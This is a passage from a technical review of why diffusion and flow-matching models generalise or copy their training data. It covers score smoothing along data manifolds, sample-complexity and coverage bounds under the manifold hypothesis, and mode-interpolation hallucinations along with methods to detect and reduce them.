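Farghly and colleagues also smoothed the score of 100 handwritten fours from MNIST, which an autoencoder had compressed to 32 numbers each. To approximate the manifold of fours, they used all the fours in the dataset. With little smoothing, the model reproduced training images. With more smoothing, it produced new digits that still looked like fours, whereas a kernel density estimate soon produced poor images.

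The measured distances support this comparison, though less strongly than the pictures. As the kernel density estimate widened, its samples moved away from the full set of fours exactly as fast as they moved away from the 100 training images. Samples from the smoothed score were sometimes closer to fours outside the training set. This suggests they moved along the manifold, but a finite set of fours only roughly approximates it. The autoencoder may also have made the manifold flatter than it is in pixel space.

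Smoothing worked less well on pixels. In one test, Farghly and colleagues used 16 training images of a bright spot at different positions around a circle, so the true manifold was a closed curve in 4,096 dimensions. With ordinary Gaussian smoothing, samples stayed only slightly closer to this curve than samples from a kernel density estimate. Smoothing along the curve itself kept them much closer, though less so when the spot was small and the curve bent more sharply. On a closed curve of MNIST digits, strong Gaussian smoothing produced blurred averages of training images, and their Fréchet distance from held-out images rose steeply.

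Smoothing along the curve requires information about the curve's shape, which a network does not have. Farghly and colleagues note that diffusion models generalise well on photographs even though the manifolds of real images are probably highly curved. They conclude that other biases must also contribute.

### Which manifold the samples follow

Farghly and colleagues took training points on a wavy circle, whose radius rises and falls around it, and smoothed their empirical score with windows of different sizes. Narrow windows gave samples that followed the waves, wider ones gave a plain circle, and still wider ones collapsed the samples to the centre. When they instead smoothed along one chosen curve, the samples followed that curve, whether it was wavy or plain.

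Many manifolds can therefore interpolate a finite set of training points, and the smoothing selects one. Farghly and colleagues extend their bound to manifolds that only pass near the data. The bound is smallest for manifolds that bend gently and stay close to the training points, but a manifold that bends less may have to lie farther from them. The bound also doesn't cover manifolds that bend too sharply for the width of the smoothing window, which is consistent with wide smoothing removing the waves. But an upper bound can't prove which manifold the samples will follow.

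Farghly and colleagues conclude that the aim in practice is to choose a plausible interpolating manifold rather than to recover a true one. They hold that the correct interpolation depends on the task. Vastola (2025) similarly argues in *Generalization through variance* that the smooth distribution behind CIFAR-10 exists only in a "Platonic" sense.

This goes too far if the data come from a source that can produce more. If new samples keep landing on the waves, the plain circle is wrong, even if it passes close to every training point. "The true manifold" then means the support of that source, and held-out data can test a model's estimate of it. If nobody has specified the source, no data can settle which manifold is the true one. Someone who only wants attractive pictures may also be satisfied with a manifold that differs from the source's.

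### Ridges of the noised training set

He and colleagues avoid the question of a true manifold. At each noise level, they follow samples relative to the ridges, or crests of density, of the noised training set. They choose the ridge's dimension, which is the number of directions along it. For the two training points in the plane, the one-dimensional ridge is the horizontal axis.

He and colleagues divide sampling into three stages:

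1. **Reach:** the sample enters a neighbourhood of the ridge.
2. **Align:** its distance from the ridge shrinks. Its final distance depends on how much normal training error accumulates, meaning error in directions across the ridge.
3. **Slide:** the sample moves along the ridge towards a nearby training point. How far from that point it ends depends on the tangential training error, which lies along the ridge.

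A model with low normal error and substantial tangential error produces new samples near the ridge. If both errors are small, it copies training points. The theorems for the last two stages give upper bounds on how far samples can end from the ridge or a training point, but they do not prove that samples fill the gaps between those points.

He and colleagues have a more detailed result for two training points and a simple network with random, fixed first-layer weights. The correct output is zero perpendicular to the line through the points, and the network produces it from the start if its output weights in that direction begin at zero. The correct output along the line is a steep tanh curve. A network of finite width cannot match this curve exactly, so some tangential error remains even after complete training. A wider network has less of this error and copies the training points more.

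They tested this on points at (±3, 0), varying how much the training loss counted errors at low noise. The samples always stayed close to the horizontal axis, but they clustered at the training points when low-noise errors counted most and spread widely between them when these errors counted least. The average tangential loss did not predict this spread. Errors late in sampling have a large effect on the final position, so the weighting that counted low-noise errors least gave the widest spread even though its loss could be fairly small.

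With training points at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 5), the ridge was bent and the samples followed the bend. He and colleagues also trained a network on images of the digits 4 and 8, each compressed to 32 numbers. Averaged over 200 sampling paths, the distance to the ridge fell and levelled off after about 900 steps. Movement along the ridge slowed more gradually and stopped only near the end. He and colleagues suggest that samples spend most of the time aligning with the ridge and have little time left to slide all the way to a training point.

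As with the square's edges in the earlier example, these experiments do not show whether the samples are valid, because a ridge can pass through places where the true distribution has no data.

### Whether noise in the training target causes generalisation

The target in diffusion training points back to the training point that was noised, so it equals the empirical score only on average. Vastola argues that this noise in the target is an important cause of generalisation.

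In the two-point example, the target at a noisy point on the line is either (1 − x)/t or (−1 − x)/t, depending on which training point produced it. Its variance is

(1 − tanh²(x/t)) / t².

When t is 0.1, the target's standard deviation along the line is 10 at the centre and 2.7 at x = 0.2, but almost 0 at the training points. Perpendicular to the line, the target is always −y/t, so it has no variance. Vastola argues that the errors caused by the target's variance therefore tend to make the model fill gaps between training points without moving samples off the manifold. These errors should hardly affect outliers, which have no close neighbours.

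Vastola analyses linear models and very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. Averaged over many training runs, errors in the learned score act like extra noise in the sampler. If the learned score is correct on average, only this extra noise keeps the model from copying its training data. The noise's strength depends on the ratio of model features to noisy training examples, so it vanishes if a model of fixed size sees unlimited examples. The CIFAR-10 model of Karras and colleagues has 56 million parameters and saw 200 million noisy examples, so the comparable ratio of parameters to examples is about 0.28.

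Even in Vastola's theory, a model does not always fill the gaps between training points. In the theory's simplest version, the extra noise can make samples leave the gaps faster, which lowers the probability there. With four training points at the corners of a square, linear models filled in either a square or a cross, depending on their features and the square's orientation.

Bertrand, Gagneux and colleagues (2025), in *On the Closed-Form of Flow Matching*, dispute that Vastola's explanation applies to realistic images. They compared the noisy target with the exact one at different times in flow matching, where time runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (data). For points on two crescents in the plane, the two targets differed for much of the process. For CIFAR-10, the targets already pointed in almost the same direction by time 0.2. In high dimension, a noisy image is usually much closer to the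 image it came from than to any other, so the target has little randomness left.

They then trained networks on less noisy targets. For each noisy image, they averaged the directions to its original and up to 999 other training images, weighting each direction by the probability that its image had produced the noisy one. On CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of faces, Fréchet distances improved slightly as the targets became less noisy.

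This test has two weaknesses. Fréchet distance can miss copying, and Bertrand and colleagues found a model with a good test score that had memorised its 1,000 training images. The averaging also removes little noise where only two training images are plausible sources. A random batch of 1,000 from 50,000 images includes the second plausible source only about 2% of the time, so the noise remains in the same gaps that Vastola considers important. Bertrand and colleagues could reply that noisy images rarely fall in such gaps.

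Simpler experiments show more directly that smoothing can fill gaps without noise in the target. Chen fitted networks to the empirical score itself on the circle, and the networks' samples still formed polygons. Ruthotto and Treister computed their smoothed flows without random targets, and these generalised too. Target noise may still contribute in large image models. *Gradient Variance Reveals Failure Modes in Flow-Based Generative Models* (2025) reports a separate effect, in which adding noise to the paths between starting noise and images made flow models less likely to memorise which starting noise was paired with which image.

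Bertrand and colleagues also tested when during sampling a new image arises. They followed the exact velocity, which leads to a training image, up to a chosen time and then switched to a trained network. If they switched by time 0.2, the images were as new as the network's own. If they switched at 0.4 or later, the images were almost the same as training images. The noise has four times the weight of the image at time 0.2, and 1.5 times at 0.4. The network's smoothing of the velocity can therefore produce a new image only while noise still outweighs the image.

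## How many samples a manifold assumption saves

Smoothing fills the gaps between training points, and the wider the gaps, the less the data constrain the result. Narrowing the gaps takes more data, and the amount needed grows exponentially with the dimension, a problem statisticians call the *curse of dimensionality*.

If n training points fill D dimensions, a new sample lies about n^(−1/D) from the nearest training point, ignoring constants. Halving that distance takes 2^D times as many points, or about 10⁹²⁵ times as many for 32 by 32 colour images, where D = 3,072. If the data lie on a manifold of dimension k, the distance is about n^(−1/k), and halving it takes 2^k times as many points. For k = 20 that is about a million times as many, which is far fewer than without the manifold assumption but still a lot.

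A smooth density further reduces the number of samples needed. The *minimax rate* is the smallest error that any method can guarantee in the worst case. If the density along the manifold has α derivatives, this rate is n^(−(α+1)/(2α+k)) for the Wasserstein distance. The table shows what this rate implies for k = 20, ignoring constants.

| Derivatives of the density (α) | Error with a million samples | Extra data needed to halve the error |
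|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1,050,000 times |
| 1 | 0.28 | 2,048 times |
| 4 | 0.085 | 49 times |

With 3,072 in place of k, even four derivatives leave an error of 0.98 after a million samples.

### Replacing D by k

Some theorems about diffusion sampling assume that the learned score is accurate and bound the error of the resulting samples, without establishing how much training data an accurate score requires. In *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data*, Chakraborty, Berthet and Bartlett (2026) place Valentin De Bortoli's 2022 theorem for data on manifolds in this group.

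Later work answered that question, first for data that fill the whole space. Azangulov, Rousseau and Deligiannidis (2024), in *Convergence of Diffusion Models Under the Manifold Hypothesis in High-Dimensions*, trace the steps. Oko and colleagues proved that diffusion models nearly reach the minimax rate in Wasserstein distance, but with D in the exponent. Tang and Yang (2024) replaced D by k for data with a smooth density on a compact manifold. Their bound is

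D^(α+k/2) · n^(−(α+1)/(2α+k)),

which still depends heavily on D through the first factor. For 32 by 32 colour images with k = 20 and α = 1, that factor is about 10³⁸, and the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10⁴²².

Azangulov and colleagues removed this factor. Up to powers of log n, their bound on the Wasserstein distance is n^(−(α+1)/(2α+k)), provided D grows no faster than some fixed power of n. They assume a smooth, compact manifold whose reach exceeds a known minimum, and a smooth density on it that lies between two positive limits.

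Their proof depends on how noise enters the score. The expected clean point is a weighted average, and the weights depend on how much closer the noisy point is to one candidate y than to another, y′. The noise z affects this comparison only through the product z · (y − y′), which is Gaussian with standard deviation ‖y − y′‖, whether z has 20 coordinates or 3,000. The noise in the many directions off the manifold therefore cancels, and the proof only has to control the product for all pairs of points on the manifold at once.

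### Bounds for flow matching

Earlier bounds for flow matching had D in the exponent. Chakraborty and colleagues cite one of order n^(−1/(D+5)), which is 0.996 for a million colour images of 32 by 32 pixels. Their own bound, from October 2026, is about n^(−1/k) for data on a compact k-dimensional manifold. It holds with high probability and covers a family of Wasserstein distances, including those that penalise large displacements more heavily. They assume only that the data are drawn independently from a distribution inside the unit cube, with no condition on reach or density. Like the diffusion bounds above, theirs uses the Wasserstein dimension, so the data need not lie on a manifold.

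However, the bound does not rule out copying. The training set itself approaches the true distribution at the rate n^(−1/k), so a model that returned training images would satisfy the bound. The proof relies on this convergence, because it shows that the model comes close to the noised training set, which is close to the true distribution.

The network is also unrealistically large. For straight paths and the ordinary Wasserstein distance, Chakraborty and colleagues prescribe on the order of n^((17D+50)/k) weights. With a million 32 by 32 colour images and k = 20, this comes to more than 10^15,000 weights. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best network of this size.

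To illustrate the role of k, they used an adversarial network to generate images of dogs, bubbles and goldfish, with either 10 or 100 of its inputs free to vary. They then trained flow models on 1,000 to 10,000 of these images. Fréchet distances to held-out images were consistently lower with 10 free inputs, and the gap widened slightly as the training sets grew.

This fits the theory but only weakly supports the rate. Images with 10 free inputs vary less, so they may be easier to model for other reasons. Every model also trained for 50 passes through its data, so models with the largest training sets received ten times as many updates as those with the smallest. Part of the improvement with more data may come from longer training.

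### Covering the manifold without learning the density

Shen and colleagues set a different goal, coverage, which requires the model to give every region down to size δ at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. In their full definition, a sample counts towards a region if it lies within a small distance of the manifold and its nearest point on the manifold is in that region.

They compare the model with a *surrogate*, a distribution that covers the manifold but doesn't have the right frequencies. They construct it by adding Gaussian noise of variance t₀ to the true data and moving each noisy point to the nearest point on the manifold. They set t₀ to a quarter of the smallest reach the manifold could have. On the unit circle this gives t₀ = 0.25, or a standard deviation of 0.5. The surrogate puts some samples on every arc of the circle, but with the wrong frequencies. If 90% of the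 data lie in the upper half, for example, about 78% of the surrogate's samples do.

The sampler approximates the surrogate in two stages. The first, large-noise stage runs the stochastic equation from high noise down to t₀. Shen and colleagues assume that the network nearly minimises its training loss here, so the sampler follows the empirical score and ends near the noised training set. This is harmless while the noise is wide, because the density of the noised training set at any point is the average height of n independent bumps, one per training point, and its squared error shrinks like 1/n whatever the value of k. They prove that the KL divergence between the noised true distribution and the noised training set is of order log n / n.

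This rate is much faster than n^(−1/k), but the two rates are for different targets. The faster one applies to a target that doesn't require recovering fine detail in the density. The sampler Blur, which adds a fixed amount of noise to training points, approaches a noised version of the true distribution just as fast.

In the small-noise stage, the sampler switches to the probability flow. Shen and colleagues assume that the network's score equals the displacement to the nearest point on some smooth k-dimensional manifold, divided by t. The flow then moves each sample close to its projection on this learned manifold. Because the pull towards the manifold dominates the score at low noise, a coarse fit is enough. The training loss near each data point may exceed the best achievable loss by an amount that grows like 1/t.

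### Rates for the manifold and for coverage

The rates depend on the manifold's smoothness β, the number of derivatives it has. With n training points on a k-dimensional manifold, neighbouring points are about n^(−1/k) apart. A polynomial of degree β − 1 fitted to a patch of that size has an error of about the patch size raised to the power β, which is n^(−β/k). Shen and colleagues prove that the Hausdorff distance between the learned and true manifolds shrinks at this rate, which is the best possible up to logarithmic factors.

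The nearest point on a surface is harder to recover than the surface itself. If a point lies 0.25 above a flat surface, moving 0.01 sideways from the nearest point on the surface increases the distance by only 0.0002. An error of 0.0001 in the learned surface can therefore shift the nearest point by about 0.01. The error in the nearest point scales as the square root of the error in the surface. Bounding how far the flow drifts sideways introduces a second square root, so the coverage scale is n^(−β/4k). Shen and colleagues leave open whether the factor of 4 can be improved.

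For a million samples and k = 20, without constants and logarithms, the theorem gives:

| Smoothness β | Distance between manifolds | Error in nearest point | Coverage scale δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.0040 | 0.063 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 0.000016 | 0.0040 | 0.063 |

The million training points alone cover the manifold at a scale of about 0.50. With smoothness β = 4, the theorem guarantees the same scale, and with β = 2 it guarantees only a coarser one. With β = 8 it guarantees a scale of 0.25, which the training points alone would reach only if there were 10¹² of them.

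However, a million samples may be too few for the theorem, which holds only for sufficiently large n. A polynomial of degree 7 in 20 variables has 888,030 coefficients, and determining them without other information takes at least that many points, so the whole dataset would barely be enough for a single patch.

### From the surrogate to the model's samples

The coverage theorem applies to the true distribution after noising and projection onto the learned manifold. The model's samples follow a slightly different distribution, and a separate theorem bounds the squared Hellinger distance between the two. This is the integral of the squared difference between the square roots of the two densities. If one distribution gives zero probability to a region where the other gives probability m, the squared distance is at least m.

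The permitted difference is about 1/n, or one in a million in the example. But with β = 8, a region of size 0.25 has a probability of about 0.25²⁰, or 10⁻¹², so the model could miss about a million such regions without violating the bound. In general, a region at the theorem's scale has probability n^(−β/4), which is below 1/n whenever β exceeds 4. The two theorems together therefore do not prove that the model covers every region at a finer scale than the training set does.

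They do imply the weaker but still useful result that the regions the model neglects have a combined probability of order 1/n, if the large-noise training is accurate enough. If we ignore constants, a model in the example would cover almost all regions of size 0.25, even though the training points would reach only about a millionth of them.

Coverage also permits leakage, because it sets a minimum for each region but does not restrict where the remaining samples go. In the theorem's idealised model, the score is zero at any point farther than half the minimum reach from every training point, so a sample that the first stage leaves there never moves again. On a densely sampled unit circle, this happens to about 30% of samples, which stay more than 0.5 from the circle. A real network would probably pull many of them back, but the proof does not show this.

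### Constants that depend on D

This difficulty becomes severe in high dimensions. Suppose that 32 by 32 colour images lie on a manifold with k = 20 and a reach of 1. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each of the 3,052 normal directions moves an image about 28 from the manifold, so almost no noisy image is close enough for the small-noise theorem to apply.

The guaranteed fraction in the definition of coverage does not depend on n, but one of its factors is the probability that the noise in the normal directions is shorter than half the reach, which is below 10^(−4,600) in this example. Another factor is 6^(−k), or about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶. The guaranteed fraction is therefore positive but too small to be useful for images.

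Reducing t₀ would keep the noisy images closer to the manifold, but it would weaken the large-noise stage. If the data lie in a ball of radius R, the bound on the divergence there is at least

2^(D/2) · exp(8.5 R²/t₀) / n.

Even for the unit circle with t₀ = 0.25, this bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds 10¹⁵. For the images, its first factor alone is about 10⁴⁶². These are upper bounds, so the true errors may be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't imply that they are.

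### Geometry before copying in a trained network

Shen and colleagues also trained networks on 5 by 5 rotation matrices, which have 25 entries but form a manifold of dimension 10. They used between 50 and 1,000 training matrices and varied the network's size and regularisation. Early in training, the generated samples quickly moved closer to the manifold and few were copies of training matrices, with copying becoming a problem only later. The learned score also aligned early with the direction to the nearest rotation.

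A sample counted as a copy if its squared distance to the nearest training point was less than half that to the second nearest. On a well-sampled ten-dimensional manifold, about 3% of fresh draws would meet this condition, so a small share of samples could be flagged even if the model copied nothing.

The networks had no built-in bias towards a smooth manifold, so the early alignment is evidence that ordinary training can produce such a bias. But rotation matrices are an unusually favourable case, because they form a smooth manifold with no boundary and with known dimension and reach. The reported curves show which of the two effects appears first, but they do not test the predicted rates or measure coverage.

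### How realistic the assumptions are

Photographs are unlikely to meet the conditions of the coverage theorem. It requires a manifold without a boundary, but pixel values have limits, so the family of pictures made by increasing a photograph's contrast ends when pixels reach black or white. The theorem also requires a single connected manifold of known dimension, whereas measured dimensions vary within image datasets.

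The theorem requires the density along the manifold to stay above a positive minimum, and the fraction it guarantees is proportional to the ratio of the minimum density to the maximum. Guth and colleagues found photographs whose densities differed by a factor of about 10^14,000. Their densities are for the full pixel space, so the figures are not directly comparable, but even a far smaller variation would make the guaranteed fraction negligible. The theorem does have an advantage over the bounds for learning the full distribution, because it does not require the density to be smooth.

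Shen and colleagues describe their restriction on the network as arguably the most important in their framework. They allow only scores that, at low noise, pull towards a smooth k-dimensional manifold passing through all the training points. The manifold's tangents at those points must be within 18 degrees of estimates made from the data, and those estimates must be within 18 degrees of the true tangents. The empirical score pulls towards isolated points, a set of dimension 0, so the restriction excludes it. The theorem therefore shows what follows if a network learns a score that pulls towards a smooth surface rather than isolated points, but not why it would learn one.

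### Approximating a function in D dimensions

Even if the data lie on a k-dimensional manifold, the network must compute a score or velocity at noisy points, which fill all D dimensions. In *Flow Matching from Viewpoint of Proximal Operators*, Fukumizu, Huang and colleagues (2026) show what is needed to replace D with k for a version of flow matching that pairs noise with data to minimise the total squared distance within each batch.

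The velocity depends on D coordinates and time, so it has D + 1 inputs. If it has s derivatives, standard approximation theory gives an error of about L^(−s/(2s+D+1)) after L batches. With s = 2, reducing this error to 0.1 would take about 10^1,538 batches for 32 by 32 colour images. Replacing D with k = 20 would reduce this to about 3 × 10¹² batches.

To justify that replacement, Fukumizu and colleagues need the data to lie on a smooth manifold and the pairing between noise and data to be sufficiently regular. The circle shows how the pairing can fail to be regular. If the noise fills a disc evenly, the best pairing sends each noise point to the nearest point on the circle. This map jumps at the centre, where nearby noise points can go to opposite sides of the circle. If the noise fills only a ring around the centre, the pairing is continuous.

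Their theorem bounds the Wasserstein distance, at a time before sampling finishes, between the model and an idealised one that uses the best pairing for the whole distribution. Small batches add an error of order B^(−1/k), where B is the batch size. For k = 20 and B = 1,024, the batch size in their CIFAR-10 experiment, this error is about 0.71, ignoring constants. They also assume that every batch is a fresh draw from the true distribution, so the theorem does not address memorisation of a finite training set.

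Chakraborty and colleagues avoid these smoothness conditions, but their proof requires a network whose size grows exponentially with D. Low intrinsic dimension can thus reduce the number of samples a proof requires without reducing the size of the network.

### What the theorems imply for a particular model

All these results describe what a suitable network would achieve, given enough data and successful training. To apply one to a trained image generator, we would have to know the manifold's dimension, reach and smoothness, the constants in the bound, and how close training came to the assumed optimum. Nobody knows these quantities for photographs. The theorems can therefore support the claim that low-dimensional structure makes it possible to learn from fewer samples, but they do not show that a particular generator has learned the structure.

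Theorems that assume an accurate score need only the score's error, but that error can't be measured directly because the true score is unknown. Azangulov and colleagues explain that the denoising loss on held-out data equals the error plus a constant that depends on the true distribution. Held-out loss can therefore show which of two networks has the more accurate score on average, but not how large either network's error is.

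Training on synthetic datasets of different sizes, drawn from a known distribution, can test the predicted rate. At the rate n^(−1/k) with k = 20, ten times as much data should reduce the Wasserstein distance by about 11%. With D = 3,072 in place of k, the reduction would be less than 0.1%. Such an experiment could show that the error depends on k, but not that the model generalises, because a model that copied its training set would produce the same 11% reduction.

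## How samples leave the support: gaps between components and broken rules

Diffusion models sometimes generate hands with six fingers or shadows that do not match the objects casting them. According to the theorems on the score, samples end up on the data's support if the score is accurate enough, so some condition of those theorems must fail when a model makes these errors. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) call a sample a *hallucination* if the true distribution gives it zero or negligible density. They attribute many hallucinations to *mode interpolation*, in which a model generates points between separate clusters of data, or modes.

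### Samples between clusters

The simplest data in their experiments lie on a line, in three equally common Gaussian clusters centred at 1, 2 and 3, each with standard deviation 0.05. A lightly noised point between 1 and 2 almost certainly came from the nearer cluster, so the ideal denoiser's output jumps at the midpoint. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the output rises there from about 1.1 to 1.9, with 80% of the rise within an interval of length 0.055. Only about 7 in a million noised training points fall in that interval, so smoothing out the jump barely raises a network's training loss. If the network's output rises only as fast as its input, its score in the gap is zero and samples stay there, as in the earlier example with two training points.

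Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 50,000 points from the three clusters and drew 100 million samples. A small share fell between neighbouring clusters, where the training set had no points. This share shrank with more training data or more sampling steps. When they moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between it and its neighbour.

They then arranged 25 clusters in a square grid in the plane. Samples appeared between two clusters only if the clusters were nearest neighbours, and not if they were diagonal neighbours.

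Aithal and colleagues used Gaussian clusters, for which the exact score is known, and found that the learned score was much smoother between clusters. Sampling with the exact score produced no interpolated samples. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) varied the score's smoothness on similar data. A stronger penalty on the network's weights or a smaller training set made the score smoother and put more samples in the gaps.

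Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, argue that smoothing is not the only cause. They prove that, even with an exact score, a deterministic sampler can move to the line between two cluster centres and get stuck near its midpoint, whereas fresh noise can carry a stochastic sampler away. On a grid of 25 clusters, the deterministic sampler produced many more interpolated samples than the stochastic one from the same trained network, even when both took the same steps.

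The proof alone does not explain this difference, because both samplers reproduce the true distribution when the score is exact and the starting distribution is right. In the example on the line, only about one path in a billion would then end in a gap, more than six standard deviations from every centre. Errors in the learned score are therefore probably involved, and fresh noise probably moves samples out of places where the network's pull is too weak. Ashiq and colleagues also found that a deterministic sampler hallucinates less if it takes a few stochastic steps near the midpoint.

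### Shapes and hands

Aithal and colleagues drew 5,000 pictures with three columns and trained a generative model on them. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half. No training picture had two of the same shape, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal representation, because a picture with two squares is not a pixel average of valid pictures. They plotted these representations in two dimensions using t-SNE, a method designed to place similar items close together. Pictures with two squares fell between those with a square near the top and those with one near the bottom. This is weaker evidence than the Gaussian tests, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve distances between groups.

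Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background. Some of the generated hands had missing fingers, and others had six to eight. They present this as mode interpolation in real data, but they did not identify the clusters the model was interpolating between. A real hand can move continuously from one pose to another, so valid images may connect the two poses. Even if the data had no gap, a model could then produce an extra finger by cutting across a curved family of images, as Chen's networks cut across the circle.

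### A detector based on the sampling path

At every step of sampling, the network estimates the clean image. Near the jump between two clusters, a small movement of the sample changes this estimate a lot. Aithal and colleagues therefore calculate the variance of the estimates over a range of steps and discard samples with high variance.

| Data | Bad samples removed | Good samples kept |
|---|---|---|
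| Clusters on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

On the three synthetic datasets, the detector removed just over 95% of bad samples on average and kept 96% of good ones. If 5% of the shape pictures are bad, filtering lowers that to about 0.3%, though half of the discarded pictures are good. The result for hands comes from about 130 manually labelled images. The user also has to choose the range of steps for each dataset, which was the last 15 steps for clusters on a line and an early part of sampling for shapes. *When to Lock Attention* (2026) applies the same measure to video generation.

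The detector did much worse in tests by Triaridis, Graikos and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance*. Discarding the 10% of samples with the highest variance reduced the number of hallucinations by 12% and 18% on two sets of shapes and by 9% on hands. Discarding 10% at random would have reduced the number by about 10%, if the discarded samples were not replaced. The tests used a deterministic sampler with only 25 steps, which may explain part of the difference from the original results.

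Filtering matters more when a model trains on its own output. Aithal and colleagues trained each new model on samples from the previous one, and after 20 rounds the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Discarding high-variance samples before each round slowed the deterioration. Bhosale and colleagues generated pictures of playing cards, which they could check exactly for validity. They added only the valid ones to the original training set, and the share of invalid cards fell from 8.0% to 1.1% over six rounds.

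### How much a generator has to stretch its noise

Researchers studied the same problem in adversarial networks before diffusion models became common. *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) points out that a continuous generator must place some samples in the gaps. Brown and colleagues later used this limit in their test for separate pieces.

Tanielian, Issenhuth and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Disconnected Manifolds*, calculated how many samples land in the gap between components. Suppose the data form two equally common pieces a distance g apart, and the generator's output changes by at most L times any change in its input noise. The noise must then change by at least g/L to cross the gap. If the noise is a single number drawn from a standard Gaussian, and positive and negative values go to different pieces, values within g/(2L) of zero land in the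 gap. With g = 1 and L = 10, these values make up 4% of samples.

Adding coordinates to the noise does not help the generator avoid stray samples. Of all the ways to divide Gaussian noise into two equal halves, a flat cut has the least probability near the boundary, so the theorem of Tanielian and colleagues gives the same 4% minimum in any dimension. More pieces create more boundaries. Under an additional assumption about how the generator divides its noise, the minimum share of stray samples is about 5% for 1,000 pieces and about 18% for a million.

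They also proposed discarding samples from regions where small changes in the input noise change the generator's output most. With nine Gaussian clusters, almost all the remaining samples were valid after 30% were discarded. On MNIST, discarding 20% raised precision from 91.2% to 93.3% but lowered recall from 93.7% to 91.8%.

Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues (2022), in *Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?*, asked how much stretching an exact fit requires. For two equally common Gaussian clusters with standard deviation σ and centres a distance d apart, they proved that

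L ≥ σ · exp(d²/(8σ²)).

If σ is 1 and d is 20, L must be at least 5 × 10²¹. Three kinds of model were trained on 50,000 points from clusters separated by a gap. The variational autoencoder put many samples in the gap, and the adversarial network left out parts of the data. The diffusion model had neither problem.

Salmona and colleagues suggest that a diffusion model can stretch its noise this much because it applies the network many times. For example, 73 steps that each double small distances would stretch them more than enough. The topological limit still applies to a sampler that stops before the noise reaches zero, but the model can satisfy it while producing very few stray samples.

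This result seems to conflict with that of Aithal and colleagues, whose neighbouring clusters were also 20 standard deviations apart. They probably drew enough samples to see a rare event. In a similar test with three clusters on a line, Bhosale and colleagues found only about 5 stray samples in 100,000, which could easily be missed in a histogram.

### Training a steeper score

Bhosale and colleagues try to reduce hallucinations by making the learned score change more steeply. They add a term to the training loss that is large when the score changes slowly from place to place. Calculating this change exactly takes too much compute for images, so they approximate it with variances that the network learns to predict. The term has more weight at low noise.

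The table shows the percentage of generated images that their checks classed as invalid. "Pixel model" means a diffusion model trained directly on pixels.

| Data | Pixel model | With penalty | Latent model | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes | 29.5 | 3.0 | 7.2 | 4.7 |
| Playing cards | 22.4 | 2.3 | 17.6 | 7.6 |
| Chessboards | 71.0 | 56.0 | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| MNIST digits | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
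| Hands | 23.3 | 5.2 | 19.7 | 16.5 |

The rate fell in every case, though each figure comes from only about 600 images. For the pixel model on hands, the same paper elsewhere gives 11.0% before and 5.0% after. The rates for shapes can't be compared with Aithal and colleagues' 5%, because Bhosale and colleagues counted more kinds of error.

A steeper score could also bring a model closer to the empirical score, and so to copying its training data. With chessboards, a program can check both whether a position breaks the basic rules and whether it was in the training set. Of 190,000 generated boards, the number that were valid and new rose from 60,842 to 77,421, so the drop in errors did not come only from more copying. But training the network to predict variances, without the penalty, raised the number to 69,950, more than half of the gain.

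To explain the method, Bhosale and colleagues prove a lower bound on leakage, assuming that the support is a union of separate manifolds. Consider a point at distance δ from the support. If the model's score has size at most S and changes by at most L per unit of distance, the model's density at the point is at least

C · exp(−Sδ − ½Lδ²),

where C is its lowest density on the support. With S = 10 and L = 100, the density at a distance of 0.1 is at least 22% of C. With L = 10,000, the bound is negligible.

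The bound supports their explanation less directly than they suggest. They define S as the largest score anywhere near the support, so the density is at least C · exp(−Sδ), which does not depend on L. Their proof also works if S is the largest score on the support itself, and the bound then does depend on L. Even so, a larger L only allows the density to fall faster and does not ensure that it does. In practice, too strong a penalty raised the rate of hallucinations again.

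### Guiding samples during generation

One can also correct samples during generation. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes sharpening the score between clusters using the score's Laplacian, which here measures how the log-density curves.

Triaridis and colleagues object to sharpening the score everywhere, because some interpolation is useful. Blending two skin tones gives another plausible hand, but blending two finger positions may give a sixth finger. The smoothing that lets a model generalise in one direction can therefore produce errors in another. At each step, their method uses a classifier to find the noisy image's most probable class, then steers the sample towards it. The user chooses classes so that blending them would produce the errors to avoid.

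This reduced hallucinations by 74% and 73% on the two sets of shapes and by 45% on hands. Ordinary guidance, which fixes the class at the start, reduced them by 11% on the first set of shapes and 18% on hands, but increased them by 2% on the second set of shapes. Of two directions examined in the shape pictures, guidance sharpened the score along the one that changed the type of one shape, but not along the one that only moved a shape.

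Steering can reduce variety. Triaridis and colleagues report that their steering method loses little recall on ImageNet, but Bhosale and colleagues note that its recall is 0.23, compared with 0.51 for their own method, and interpret this as missing variety. The underlying models differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of steering.

In *Temporal Alignment Guidance*, Park, Jung and colleagues (2025) instead correct samples that drift away from the noised data. They train a second network to recognise an image's noise level. A drifted sample often looks as if it has a different noise level from the one the sampler has reached, so they move it in the direction that makes the correct level more probable.

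The method helps most when sampling uses few steps. On CIFAR-10 it lowered the Fréchet distance from 460 to 271 with one step, from 106 to 93 with ten, and only from 67.6 to 66.5 with a hundred. It also helped when other guidance pushed samples towards a desired property. Most of the tests measured image quality, so they do not show whether the method prevents extra fingers. The closest test used molecules. When combined with a standard guidance method, the method raised a stability score in all six property tests.

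### Rules that define a thinner manifold

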